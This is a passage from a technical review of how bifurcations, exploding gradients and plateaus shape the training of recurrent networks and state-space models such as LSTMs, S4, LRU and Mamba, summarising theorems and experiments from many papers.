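Pascanu and colleagues found a steep wall in the loss surface of a one-unit sigmoid network whose loss is computed after 50 steps. An ordinary gradient step taken at the wall can move the weights very far. They proposed gradient clipping, which shortens the step whenever the gradient exceeds a threshold. Clipping doesn't change the attractors that the network has at given weights, so if it removes a loss spike, the length of the step was part of the cause.

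### Exploding and vanishing gradients in piecewise-linear networks

Eisenmann and colleagues turned Doya's idea into theorems for networks of the form

$$z_t=Az_{t-1}+W\max(z_{t-1},0)+Cs_t+d,$$

where $z$ is the state, $s$ the input, $d$ the bias and $\max(z,0)$ the ReLU. The signs of $M$ units divide the state space into $2^M$ regions, and the update is linear inside each one. This makes it possible to calculate fixed points and cycles exactly.

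In their first theorem, Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the loss gradient diverges at a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, for every starting state in the attractor's basin. In this bifurcation, a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. For example, in a region where a one-unit network follows $z_t=az_{t-1}+d$, the fixed point is $d/(1-a)$. With $d=1$, it moves from 10 to 100 as $a$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and its derivative with respect to $a$ increases from 100 to 10,000.

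The proof holds only as the sequence length goes to infinity, unless the state starts exactly on the fixed point or cycle. If the one-unit network starts at zero and runs for $T$ steps, its derivative at $a=1$ is $T(T-1)/2$, which is 4,950 for 100 steps and 499,500 for 1,000. A loss computed on finite sequences is continuous in the weights because the network is a composition of continuous functions. The loss surface therefore has cliffs but no discontinuities, and the loss can spike at a cliff only because training steps have finite size.

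The second theorem concerns border-collision bifurcations, in which a point of the attractor reaches the border between two regions and the attractor changes qualitatively, for example by losing its stability or by disappearing together with another fixed point or cycle. According to the theorem, the gradient of the loss vanishes. This could slow training and so might explain a plateau. However, the proof covers only derivatives with respect to $A$ and $W$, and it relies on weights that multiply the state of the unit at the border. That state is zero at the collision, so small changes in those weights have no immediate effect.

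The fixed point's derivative with respect to the bias need not vanish at a border collision. Take a one-unit network that multiplies its state by 0.4 when the state is negative and by −2 when it is positive, then adds a bias $d$ in both cases. For negative $d$, the network has a stable fixed point at $d/0.6$. When $d$ passes zero, this fixed point becomes unstable and a stable two-step cycle replaces it. Just before the collision, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the factor 0.4 is $d/0.36$, which goes to zero as $d$ does, but its derivative with respect to $d$ remains 1.67. A network with trainable biases can therefore pass through a border collision at an ordinary speed during training.

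A vanishing gradient also doesn't have to come with a jump in the loss. Eisenmann and colleagues explain that whether it does depends on the dynamics on both sides of the bifurcation. For instance, if a stable fixed point becomes unstable, the gradient can explode immediately afterwards.

### Loss spikes in trained networks

Eisenmann and colleagues developed a search algorithm, SCYFI, to find bifurcations during training. It starts with a guess about which region each point of a cycle lies in, solves a linear equation for the points, and checks whether their signs match the guess. If they don't, the signs it found become the next guess. Running the search at successive training steps shows when a fixed point or cycle appears, disappears or changes stability.

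Their simplest example is a network that learns to reproduce a cycle of 16 states. They trained only two of its parameters so that they could plot the loss surface and the bifurcation curves together. The steep cliffs in the loss lay along the curves. In both training runs they plotted, the loss jumped and the gradient surged as soon as the parameters crossed a curve.

The second example used recordings of the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. The network had 6 latent states, 20 hidden units and 272 parameters, and its state space contained $2^{20}$, or about a million, linear regions. After successful training, it reproduced the neuron's spikes with a stable cycle of 39 states. The loss curve had several steep jumps, and Eisenmann and colleagues examined one in detail. The network was already producing voltage traces close to the real ones when a degenerate transcritical bifurcation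 sent its state towards minus infinity, and it lost the behaviour it had learned.

The bifurcation account fits this loss spike well. A training step moved the weights into a region where the old attractor no longer existed, and the output became useless. Two supplementary examples are closer to learning new behaviour. One network, trained on simulated data from a spiking neuron, switched from a fixed point to a cycle at a border collision. Another, with five units, lost its fixed point and gained the two-step cycle it was supposed to learn.

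Eisenmann and colleagues also tested generalised teacher forcing, a training method that keeps the loss smooth. It replaces the state $z_t$ with a mixture, $(1-\alpha)z_t+\alpha\bar z_t$, where $\bar z_t$ is inferred from the data. With only gradient clipping, the loss jumped sharply several times as a ten-unit network learned a two-dimensional cycle. With forcing at $\alpha=0.1$, the loss curve was smooth.

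The forcing multiplies the backpropagated error by $1-\alpha$ at every step, which counteracts exploding gradients. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that forcing rules out degenerate transcritical bifurcations whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $1-1/r$, where $r$ is the sum of the norms of $A$ and $W$. At $\alpha=0.1$, this guarantee holds only if $r$ is below 1.11. More than 95% of the 361 trained networks they surveyed had matrix norms between 1 and 3, and for $r=3$ the guarantee would require $\alpha$ above 0.67. The theorem may therefore not explain why the loss was smooth in their example.

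The theorem also applies only while the data are forcing the network's state, not when the network runs freely. Doya (1991) had already described this difference in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Doya trained networks to oscillate by driving their hidden units with the desired waveform, then let each network run on its own output. Doya noted that the oscillation may be unstable in this free-running mode even if learning is complete. The loss under forcing can therefore be low before the free-running network has the right attractor. If the ten-unit network of Eisenmann and colleagues began without the target cycle and ended with it, its free-running dynamics must have passed through a bifurcation while the loss fell smoothly.

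### Fast but narrow learning near a bifurcation

Hazelden and Shea-Brown tried to explain loss drops using the matrix of derivatives $D_\theta h$, which describes how each sampled hidden state responds to each weight. Backpropagation multiplies the errors by the transpose of this matrix to obtain the gradient, so if one direction in the matrix dominates, it also dominates learning.

Near a fixed point that is about to bifurcate, the state returns very slowly along one direction, $v$. Let $\alpha_t$ now be the state's position along $v$ at step $t$, and let $\mu$ measure how far the weights are past the bifurcation. The approximation is

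$$D_\theta h\approx\left(\frac{d\alpha}{d\mu}\otimes v\right)D_\theta\mu.$$

Read from right to left, the expression means that a change in the weights affects the states mainly by changing $\mu$, which moves them mainly along $v$. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this approximation center-manifold reduction of learning. They proved that its relative error becomes small when the sampled states stay near the fixed point and $d\alpha/d\mu$ is much larger than the network's other sensitivities.

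For a pitchfork bifurcation, the state initially follows $\alpha_{t+1}=(1+\mu)\alpha_t$, which gives

$$\frac{d\alpha_t}{d\mu}=t\,(1+\mu)^{t-1}\alpha_0.$$

At $\mu=0$ the sensitivity grows in proportion to $t$. The square root of the sum of its squares is 70 times $\alpha_0$ over 25 steps and 573 times $\alpha_0$ over 100 steps. The amplification is finite for finite sequences, as in the piecewise-linear case, and it begins before the bifurcation. At $\mu=-0.01$, slightly before the new attractors appear, the sensitivity after 25 steps is already 79% of its value at $\mu=0$. The amplification comes from slow decay, which also occurs in a linear recurrence near its stability boundary.

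They tested the approximation on tanh networks with 32 units and 1,056 parameters. Each network contained one of the five standard bifurcations, mixed into otherwise random and stable dynamics. They evaluated 14 distances from the bifurcation, with five random constructions of each bifurcation type. The effective rank in the table is roughly the number of independent directions in which weight changes can move the states. Both results are for the closest distance, 0.0002.

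| Bifurcation | Change in the dynamics | Effective rank | Error in $D_\theta h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | One stable fixed point becomes unstable and two stable ones appear | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | Two fixed points cross and exchange stability | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | A stable and an unstable fixed point appear together | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | A two-step cycle replaces a stable fixed point | 1.07 | 8.4% |
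| Neimark–Sacker | A closed orbit replaces a stable fixed point | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The last type has rank two because an orbit needs two dimensions. These results are strong evidence for the approximation, but they don't involve training. Hazelden and Shea-Brown built the bifurcations into the networks and don't claim that arbitrary random networks separate as cleanly.

In their first training example, a student network learns to imitate the output trajectories of a teacher network. Its loss dropped sharply near a pitchfork bifurcation, and the effective rank fell towards one at the same time. They use this run as an illustration and do the quantitative test on the 32-unit networks.

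The second example is more informative because the parts of its task compete. A network must settle at one of two fixed points or follow a closed orbit, depending on where its state starts. It learned the fixed points around training step 8,800, when the loss dropped abruptly as their first bifurcations occurred. The loss on the orbit task rose then and remained high for much longer. The network eventually learned both, so lack of capacity didn't cause the delay.

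The theory explains this interference. Let $a_m$ measure how well the error of subtask $m$ aligns with the dominant direction, and let $a$ be the sum of $a_m$ over all subtasks. Then the loss of subtask $m$ changes at the rate $-c\,a_m a$, where $c$ is positive. If the fixed-point task has an alignment of 3 and the orbit task has an alignment of −1, then $a=2$. The fixed-point loss falls at a rate of $6c$ and the orbit loss rises at $2c$, so the total falls at $4c$. Gradient flow can thus raise the loss of one subtask even though it can't raise the total loss. Predicted and observed changes agreed for most of the events examined, with a few large deviations where the approximation failed.

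They also changed the training rule. Ordinary gradient descent produced large excursions in the loss on this task. When they rescaled each step along the three most sensitive directions, the loss decreased steadily, but rescaling along only one direction was not enough. The task required the same attractors under both rules, so the excursions depended on how far each step moved along the sensitive directions.

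In a final experiment, Hazelden and Shea-Brown took a network trained on 15 neuroscience tasks, kept its weights fixed, and gradually changed an input that separates the memory phase of a task from the response phase. In one memory task, the network went from a single stable fixed point during the response to a ring of nearly stationary states during memory. Sensitivity peaked in the range of inputs where this change occurred. The experiment supports using sensitivity to detect changes in the dynamics, but the network was not being trained, so there were no loss jumps to explain.

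Hazelden and Shea-Brown caution that the diagnostic doesn't uniquely identify a bifurcation, because other slow changes in the dynamics can also raise the sensitivity and lower the effective rank. They advise against assuming that every loss jump or fall in rank marks a classical bifurcation.

### Bifurcations without jumps

Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, looked for the link during training and didn't find it. They compared an ordinary LSTM with two constrained networks. One was an LSTM kept contracting throughout training, so that under constant input its only attractor was a fixed point. The other was an orthogonal network, which keeps all eigenvalues of its recurrent matrix at magnitude 1.

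On one task, the networks had to turn a constant input into a sine wave. The LSTM's fixed point became unstable and a cycle appeared. The LSTM's final mean squared error was 0.0048, against 0.49 for the contracting LSTM, which is about the error of a network that always outputs zero. The task requires an attractor that a contracting network can't have. The orthogonal network also learned the task, with an error of 0.0041, although according to Ribeiro and colleagues its constraint prevents the bifurcation the LSTM went through.

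In another task, networks had to remember the order of two symbols among many distractors. The LSTM gained fixed points during training. The orthogonal network formed a cloud of fixed points and moved them without any bifurcation. On sequences of 500 symbols, the orthogonal network reached 97% accuracy, while the LSTM was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The contracting LSTM solved the task for sequences of up to 100 symbols, but its accuracy rose slowly, over thousands of passes through the data. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the slow learning to vanishing gradients. A network can therefore learn slowly for a long time and then succeed with only one attractor throughout training.

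The clearest counterexample is an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia articles. Its training curve was very smooth, even though the model went through bifurcations that led to periodic or chaotic behaviour under constant input. The attractors under constant input may have had little influence on the loss, because a language model receives a new word at every step and rarely has time to settle into one. The LSTM's loss did jump during training on the artificial tasks, but Ribeiro and colleagues observed no connection between these jumps and the bifurcations.

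Their negative result is limited because they plotted where the state settled after each pass through the data, in one or two dimensions, which can miss unstable cycles and short-lived changes. They also clipped large gradients, which suppresses the kind of spike that Pascanu and colleagues described. But they offer another explanation for rough training. In an LSTM with two units, the loss was full of local minima across a range of weights for which the dynamics were chaotic. An optimiser can have trouble anywhere in such a region, not only when it crosses the boundary.

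Rehmer and Kroll (2022), in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion using smaller networks. For a single tanh unit, they mapped the gradient over all combinations of recurrent weight and bias and found that it was large along the bifurcation boundaries and small elsewhere. They then started gradient descent at a recurrent weight of 1.02, just past the bifurcation at 1. The optimum was on the other side, at about 0.53. The first steps moved the weights to a distant region with small gradients, and gradient descent needed many steps to bring them back.

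A bifurcation can cause a plateau in this way, but the plateau follows a spike in the loss. The plateau's length depends on how far the step overshoots and how flat the loss is where the weights end up.

Rehmer and Kroll also propose that gated networks such as the LSTM train well because their gates move the bifurcation boundaries away from the weights that training reaches. In a simplified gated unit, a two-step cycle appears at a weight of −1 without the gate. With the gate, it appears at roughly −6 if the gate's bias starts at 1 and roughly −16 if it starts at 2, both common values. The boundary at a weight of 1 does not move if the unit's other bias is zero, so this explanation is only partial.

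Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, traced bifurcations through the training of an 81-neuron network in which each memory is an attractor. They found that bifurcations both created and destroyed memories. They describe earlier demonstrations of bifurcations during learning as "somewhat inconclusive". Their network learns by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. It doesn't use gradient descent or minimise a training loss, so the result isn't evidence about loss plateaus. It does support the narrower claim that learning a task requires a bifurcation if the task requires an attractor that the network lacks. This claim also holds for the sine-wave task.

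### What a coincidence in training time can establish

If a task requires a new attractor, any theory of the plateau would predict a loss drop near a bifurcation, because the loss can't fall far until the network has the attractor and often falls quickly afterwards. The bifurcation may be necessary to solve the task, while something else determines how long the weights take to reach it.

The pitchfork example $h_t=\tanh(wh_{t-1})$ makes this concrete. Let the state start at 0.1, and train $w$ by gradient flow so that the state is 0.9 after 20 steps. This requires $w$ to pass the bifurcation at 1. While $w$ is below 1, the final state is close to $0.1\,w^{20}$, and $w$ grows at a rate of about $0.9\times20\times0.1\,w^{19}$. The training time until the bifurcation is therefore roughly

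$$\frac{w_0^{-18}-1}{32.4},$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weight. It is about 8,000 for $w_0=0.5$ and less than 2 for $w_0=0.8$.

Both runs cross the same pitchfork bifurcation. About 80% of the initial loss remains when $w$ reaches 1, and most of it disappears within one more unit of training time. Comparing the loss curve with the attractors would therefore show a sharp drop at the bifurcation in both runs. Yet the plateaus differ in length by a factor of several thousand, and 96% of the longer one has passed before $w$ reaches 0.6. The plateau comes from a product of many small factors, as it does near the degenerate saddle of a deep linear network, and ends at the bifurcation.

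Eisenmann and colleagues expect a network to go through several bifurcations on its way to a solution, and their algorithm detects changes in unstable cycles as well as stable ones. If such changes are common, some will fall near a loss jump by chance, which is another problem with counting coincidences. A fair test would search the flat stretches of the loss curve as thoroughly as the jumps and compare how often bifurcations occur in each. The detailed analysis of one jump in the cortical-neuron network can't provide this comparison, although the map of the two-parameter network shows directly that its cliffs and bifurcation curves coincide.

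Intervening in training is more informative than observing that loss jumps coincide with bifurcations. Eisenmann and colleagues tested a look-ahead rule that checks whether a step ten times the usual size would carry the network past a bifurcation and away from a stable fixed point. If so, training takes the large step. They averaged six runs with and without the rule on recordings from neurons, and present the result as a proof of concept that the rule may speed up convergence. Faster convergence would be expected if the wrong attractor were holding training back, but a step ten times as long would also shorten the wait near a saddle or on any other flat part of the loss surface. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with equally large steps that don't cross a bifurcation.

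A bifurcation can explain the length of a plateau only if it also makes the gradient small beforehand. Border collisions do this for some weights, and Dinc and colleagues propose in *A ghost mechanism* (2025) that the slow region near a saddle-node bifurcation can too. The sensitivity that Hazelden and Shea-Brown describe instead makes gradients larger as the network approaches the bifurcation. This sensitivity can explain why a drop in loss is steep and why the drop helps one subtask at the expense of another, but not the plateau before it.

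## Whether a linear recurrence can change its attractors

A bifurcation can explain a loss jump only if the network's attractors can change. A linear recurrent network can't go from one stable fixed point to two separate ones, as the tanh unit does at its pitchfork bifurcation. If two different states $h$ and $h'$ are both fixed under the same constant input, subtracting one update from the other gives $A(h-h')=h-h'$, so every point on the line through them is also fixed.

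If all eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude below 1, a constant input $x$ produces exactly one fixed point, $h^*=(I-A)^{-1}Bx$. It attracts every state, because each step multiplies the difference $h_t-h^*$ by $A$, and the powers of $A$ shrink to zero. Training can move this point and change how the state approaches it, but it can't add a second attractor or remove this one unless an eigenvalue reaches magnitude 1.

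### What happens at the stability boundary

The simplest case is the recurrence $h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+\beta$ with a constant bias $\beta$, whose fixed point $\beta/(1-\lambda)$ diverges as $\lambda$ approaches 1. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$, there is no fixed point, and the state grows by 1 at every step. With the same bias and $\lambda=1.01$, the fixed point, −100, is unstable, and a state that starts at zero reaches about 170 after 100 steps.

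This is the degenerate transcritical bifurcation of Eisenmann and colleagues. Their piecewise-linear network turns into a set of such recurrences when its coupling weights $W$ are zero, so their theorem on diverging gradients applies here too. Linear networks can therefore bifurcate. What happens depends on where the eigenvalue meets the boundary:

| Eigenvalue on the boundary | Behaviour at the boundary | Behaviour just outside it |
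|---|---|---|
| 1, with constant input | No fixed point, and the state drifts at a steady rate | The state runs away from an unstable fixed point |
| 1, without input | A line of fixed points | The state runs away from zero |
| −1 | The state alternates between two values set by its starting point | The alternation grows |
| Complex pair of size 1 | The state circles the fixed point | The state spirals outward |

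Eisenmann and colleagues call the bifurcation a degenerate flip when an eigenvalue crosses the unit circle at −1, and a center bifurcation when a complex pair crosses it. A linear recurrence has no tanh to stop the state from growing once an eigenvalue is outside the circle, so it can only lose its single attractor or regain it.

### Tasks that approach the boundary and tasks that cross it

The leaky integrator of Bordelon and colleagues approaches the boundary without reaching it. Its state decays to zero at a rate of 1 before training and at $c_*$ afterwards. Two systems have the same attractor structure if a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns every path of one into a path of the other. With $c_*=0.01$, the change that does this replaces a positive state $h$ along the memory direction with $h^{0.01}$ and a negative one with $-|h|^{0.01}$, because $(e^{-t})^{0.01}=e^{-0.01t}$.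 The integrator therefore learns without a bifurcation, however long its memory, provided that $c_*$ is positive. It is called a "detuned line attractor" because it comes close to having a line of fixed points but does not have one.

Summing inputs without any fading is a borderline case because the exact solution, in the work of Proca and colleagues, is a recurrent weight of $b=1$. In a sum of ten inputs, a network with $b=0.999$ gives the oldest input a weight of 99.1%, and one with $b=1.001$ gives it 100.9%. The two networks have almost the same loss, but without input the first network's state decays to zero and the second's grows without limit.

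If early inputs matter most and $b$ starts below 1, training has to raise $b$ above 1. In the earlier task with seven inputs of strengths $s_i=0.5\times1.1^{7-i}$, for example, the solution is $ac=0.5$ and $b=1.1$. With $ac$ held at 0.5, the loss is 0.197 at $b=0.99$, 0.168 at $b=1$ and 0.141 at $b=1.01$. The network loses its attractor between $b=0.99$ and $b=1.01$, while the loss falls at an almost constant rate.

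### Why a finite loss has no break at the crossing

The squared error over a finite sequence is a polynomial in the weights (of degree 12 in $b$ in the seven-input example), so it has no jumps, corners or infinite slopes at $b=1$ or anywhere else.

The boundary matters only in the limit of infinitely long sequences. Consider a network with one state and independent inputs of unit variance. After 100 steps, its mean squared state is about 44 at $\lambda=0.99$, 100 at $\lambda=1$ and 314 at $\lambda=1.01$. As the number of steps grows, it approaches about 50 at $\lambda=0.99$ and grows without bound at the other two values. A loss defined over infinite time can therefore have a barrier at the boundary, as the integrator's loss does, while a loss over 100 steps only becomes steeper.

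The loss can become very steep as sequences get longer. In the example with $s_i=0.5\times1.1^{T-i}$, its slope at $b=1$ has magnitude 2.8 for 7 inputs and about 11,000 for 50. A training step that is safe for short sequences could overshoot badly on longer ones and cause a loss spike. But the slope is also large on either side of $b=1$, so we can't conclude from a spike in this region that the attractor's disappearance caused it.

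In *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that the continuous-time matrices of trained S4 layers generally had at least one eigenvalue whose real part was not negative, so these layers had lost their stable fixed point. Yet they describe S4 as stable to train. During training, S4 applies its filter directly to a fixed-length sequence instead of running the recurrence step by step. The instability became a problem only when they ran the recurrence to generate audio one sample at a time.

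### How state-space models stay inside the boundary

The original S4 matrix has the form $\Lambda+pq^*$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and $pq^*$ has low rank. (The star stands for the transpose with complex conjugation.) Its eigenvalues are hard to control because $p$ and $q$ change separately. Goel and colleagues replaced it with $\Lambda-pp^*$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\mu$, then

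$$\operatorname{Re}\mu=v^*(\operatorname{Re}\Lambda)\,v-\lVert p^*v\rVert^2 .$$

The second term can only lower the real part. If every entry of $\Lambda$ has a negative real part, so does every eigenvalue of the whole matrix. An exponential function can enforce this condition on $\Lambda$, although in the experiments the trained layers were stable even when $\Lambda$ was free to change.

The LRU isn't derived from a continuous-time equation, as the overview *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024) explains, and its formula keeps every discrete eigenvalue inside the unit disk. Orvieto and colleagues compared this with a similar exponential form that allows eigenvalue magnitudes above 1. Enforcing stability raised accuracy from 65.4% to 93.5% on Pathfinder, one of the harder Long Range Arena tasks, and from 85.4% to 87.2% on image classification. Accuracy on ListOps fell slightly,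 from 60.5% to 59.4%. In the image task, accuracy without the constraint began to fall when the largest initial eigenvalue magnitudes exceeded 0.9. With the constraint, they could raise the maximum initial magnitude to 0.99, and accuracy improved. Accuracy alone can't show whether the unconstrained networks' eigenvalues left the unit disk or the networks only suffered from steep gradients near its edge.

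The constraint also makes the state less sensitive to the trained parameter near the boundary. With $\lambda=\exp(-\exp(\nu))$, a small change in $\nu$ changes $\lambda$ by $\lambda\ln\lambda$ times as much, which goes to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The LRU also scales each input by a trainable factor that starts at $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$. If this factor is held fixed, the mean squared sensitivity of the state to $\nu$ is about 0.45 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.50 at $\lambda=0.99$, compared with 264 and 251,000 for the sensitivity to $\lambda$ itself without scaling. Zucchet and Orvieto found that this remedy works for uncorrelated inputs but only partly for correlated ones.

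Wang and Li (2023) proved in *StableSSM* that SSMs without any such parametrisation can stably approximate only targets whose memory decays exponentially. They attribute this limit to the recurrent weights converging to a stability boundary when the model learns a long memory, and they propose other parametrisations that remove the limit.

According to *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026), each entry of Mamba's diagonal matrix has the form $-\exp(\cdot)$, and the step size $\Delta_t$ is always positive. For an entry $-a$, the decay factor $e^{-a\Delta_t}$ therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every possible input.

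But the decay factor can come arbitrarily close to 1, because Mamba computes the step size with the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, which can come arbitrarily close to 0. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, calculated a guaranteed minimum step size of about $10^{-21}$ for a small trained model. For $a=1$, this guarantees only that a difference between two states halves within about $7\times10^{20}$ steps. With a step size this small, ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round the decay factor to exactly 1. The minimum is a worst-case bound, so the step sizes on real data may be much larger.

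The state can stay bounded even without a minimum step size. Humphries and Midgley use a version of Mamba with the update

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+(1-\bar A_t)\,c_t,$$

where $\bar A_t$ is the decay factor and $c_t$ depends on the input. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and $c_t$. If $c_t$ never exceeds $M$ in size and the state starts within this limit, the state never leaves it. But two different starting states need not converge. If $a=1$ and the step sizes are $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on, they add up to 1, and $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the initial difference remains forever. Convergence requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, which a positive minimum guarantees.

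### One response for each input sequence

Because an SSM has nonlinear operations between its layers, stable layers don't immediately rule out several attractors in the whole stack. A short argument does, under certain conditions. Let a layer follow

$$h_t=\alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}+b_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decay factors $\alpha_t$ and the term $b_t$ depend on the layer's current input, and no entry of $\alpha_t$ has a size above some $r<1$. Run the layer twice on the same inputs from different starting states. The term $b_t$ cancels from the difference $d_t$ between the two runs, which leaves $d_t=\alpha_t\odot d_{t-1}$ and so $\lVert d_t\rVert\le r^t\lVert d_0\rVert$. The layer is contracting.

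The next layer at first receives different inputs in the two runs, because its inputs depend on the first layer's state. With primes for the second run, its difference follows

$$d_t=\alpha_t\odot d_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad e_t=(\alpha_t-\alpha'_t)\odot h'_{t-1}+(b_t-b'_t).$$

As the first layer's states converge, so do its outputs and everything the next layer computes from them. Since $h'$ stays bounded, $e_t$ goes to zero. Unrolling the recurrence gives

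$$\lVert d_t\rVert\le r^t\lVert d_0\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}r^{t-k}\lVert e_k\rVert .$$

In this sum, the factor $r^{t-k}$ shrinks the early errors, and the late errors are already small, so $d_t$ also goes to zero. The same argument applies to the third layer and every layer above it. For a given input sequence, the stack therefore converges to the same response from every starting state.

Under constant input, this response is a fixed point, where each entry of a layer's state equals $b/(1-\alpha)$. If the operations between layers are smooth, the eigenvalues of the whole stack at this point are the decay factors of its layers, because higher layers don't affect lower ones. These factors all have magnitude below 1 throughout training. Gradient descent therefore can't create a second attractor or destabilise the existing one as long as the conditions hold, even though the stack computes a nonlinear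 function of its inputs.

The argument holds only if the inputs are bounded, which keeps the states and decay factors within limits. Normalisation at the start of each block usually bounds them. The operations between layers and the functions that compute $\alpha_t$ and $b_t$ must also be continuous. Suppose a gate switched abruptly at zero, and the first layer's output approached zero from above in one run and from below in the other. The outputs would converge, but the gate values would always differ, and so could the second layer's states. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, use tools from control theory to study stability for such gates.

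The number of attractors is also a poor predictor of behaviour over short sequences. A contracting layer with a decay factor of 0.9999 retains 90% of an initial difference after 1,000 steps, so on a sequence of that length it behaves almost as if it had a line of fixed points.

### Memory without decay

Some linear recurrences don't contract because their transition matrices have norm 1, so some differences between states keep their full length. In DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model, the matrix is $I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}$, where the vector $k_t$ and the number $\beta_t$ depend on the input. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives its eigenvalues as $1-\beta_t$ along $k_t$ and 1 in all directions orthogonal to $k_t$. An update can therefore erase information along $k_t$ and leave the rest of the state intact.

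For matrices that aren't diagonal, eigenvalues below 1 aren't enough either. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

have only zero eigenvalues, yet a network that alternates between them can multiply its state by 4 every two steps. A contraction guarantee for recurrences that depend on the input needs a bound on the norm of each matrix.

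Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows why a designer might want a norm of exactly 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) describe a solution whose state is a single number $h$, which changes to $1-h$ when the input is 1 and stays the same when it is 0. They prove that no finite-precision linear recurrence with only nonnegative real eigenvalues can solve parity at every length. Networks with a diagonal recurrence, trained on strings of up to 40 bits and tested on up to 256, did no better than guessing when their eigenvalues were between 0 and 1, but solved the task perfectly when the range was −1 to 1.

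The two stored values, 0 and 1, are not attractors, because errors never shrink. If an error changes the state from 0 to 0.1, the next input of 1 changes it to 0.9, and another 1 returns it to 0.1. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that this limit is general. If a sequence of linear updates returns several states exactly to themselves, it also leaves unchanged every error along the directions that separate them, so it can't pull nearby states back to them.

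Chung and colleagues tested this with networks trained to track the order of three items through a series of rearrangements. Noise added to the hidden state faded in Mamba and Mamba-3, but so did the information the task required. Mamba failed to learn the task with one or two layers, and two-layer Mamba-3 succeeded only up to the training length of 60 steps. Tanh networks removed the noise within tens of steps and still tracked the order after 1,000 steps. Their nonlinear recurrence allows several attractors, so their dynamics can also bifurcate during training.

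### Outputs that return as inputs

The contraction argument compares runs that receive the same inputs. When a model generates a sequence, each output becomes the next input, so the runs no longer share inputs. For example, feeding $x_t=\tanh(wh_{t-1})$ back into the contracting layer $h_t=0.5h_{t-1}+x_t$ gives a combined update with slope $0.5+w$ at zero. When $w$ rises past 0.5, zero becomes unstable and two attractors appear. At $w=1$ they are near 1.9 and −1.9. If the training inputs come from the data, such a bifurcation can leave the training loss unaffected at that moment, as in Doya's forced networks.

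In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak trained a network of 100 tanh units in closed loop to push a mass to a target and hold it there over 50 steps. The network observed the mass's position but not its velocity, and each push affected the positions it observed next. A second, identical network learned to imitate a trained controller on random inputs, so its outputs did not affect its inputs. When they tested this second network on the control task during training, its control loss rose to a sharp peak before falling. Its imitation loss improved by about a factor of ten, and its control loss by about a factor of ten thousand.

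Training with feedback had three stages. To explain them, Ger and Barak calculated the eigenvalues of the combined system formed by the mass and a linear network with a rank-one recurrent matrix. In the first stage, the network learned to push against the mass's current position, and the loss fell quickly. The recurrent weights hardly changed, so the combined system had eigenvalues $1\pm\sqrt{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the overlap between the input and output weights. Training made $\sigma$ slightly negative, so these eigenvalues formed a complex pair of size $\sqrt{1+|\sigma|}$, just outside the unit circle. For $\sigma=-0.04$, oscillations of the mass would grow about 2.7-fold in 50 steps.

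The loss then plateaued. Stronger output weights improved control early in an episode but made the later oscillations worse. The network also needed a recurrent memory to infer the velocity. The eigenvalues zigzagged inward, and the plateau ended when they entered the unit circle and the target became an attracting state. In the third stage, the network learned to bring the mass to rest quickly and without oscillation, and the loss fell again.

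In this task, a linear system does go through a bifurcation as a plateau ends. The bifurcation occurs in the combined system of network and mass, so the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix alone would not reveal it. The bifurcation doesn't determine how long the plateau lasts. Plateaus were typically shorter with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients, although the network still had to stabilise the same system.

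Feedback also affected whether a network learned one frequency at a time. Ger and Barak trained linear networks to make a cursor follow a moving target whose path combined four frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second. With feedback, the loss fell in steps, and at each step the network learned the next higher frequency. During the first plateau, the network temporarily got worse at tracking the lowest frequency as it began to learn the second. Networks trained to imitate a trained controller improved more uniformly across all four frequencies, after an initial rise in the control loss.

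## Plateaus that need neither a saddle nor a bifurcation

A stack of contracting state-space layers keeps a single attractor throughout training, so a bifurcation can't explain its plateaus as long as its inputs are external. The cause need not be a saddle either. A linear recurrent network's loss can also be flat because the remaining error lies too far back in the sequence, a mode has the wrong frequency, or a few sensitive weights require tiny training steps. In a nonlinear network, the loss can also drop suddenly when the network learns to wait without gaining or losing an attractor.

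### An error too old to affect the gradient

Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied stable linear networks in continuous time. They assumed white-noise input and a diagonal recurrence, so a network with $m$ units has the filter $\sum_i a_i e^{-w_i t}$. Every decay rate $w_i$ is positive, which rules out bifurcations. The loss compares this filter with a target $\rho(t)$:

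$$J=\int_0^\infty\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m a_i e^{-w_i t}-\rho(t)\Big)^2dt.$$

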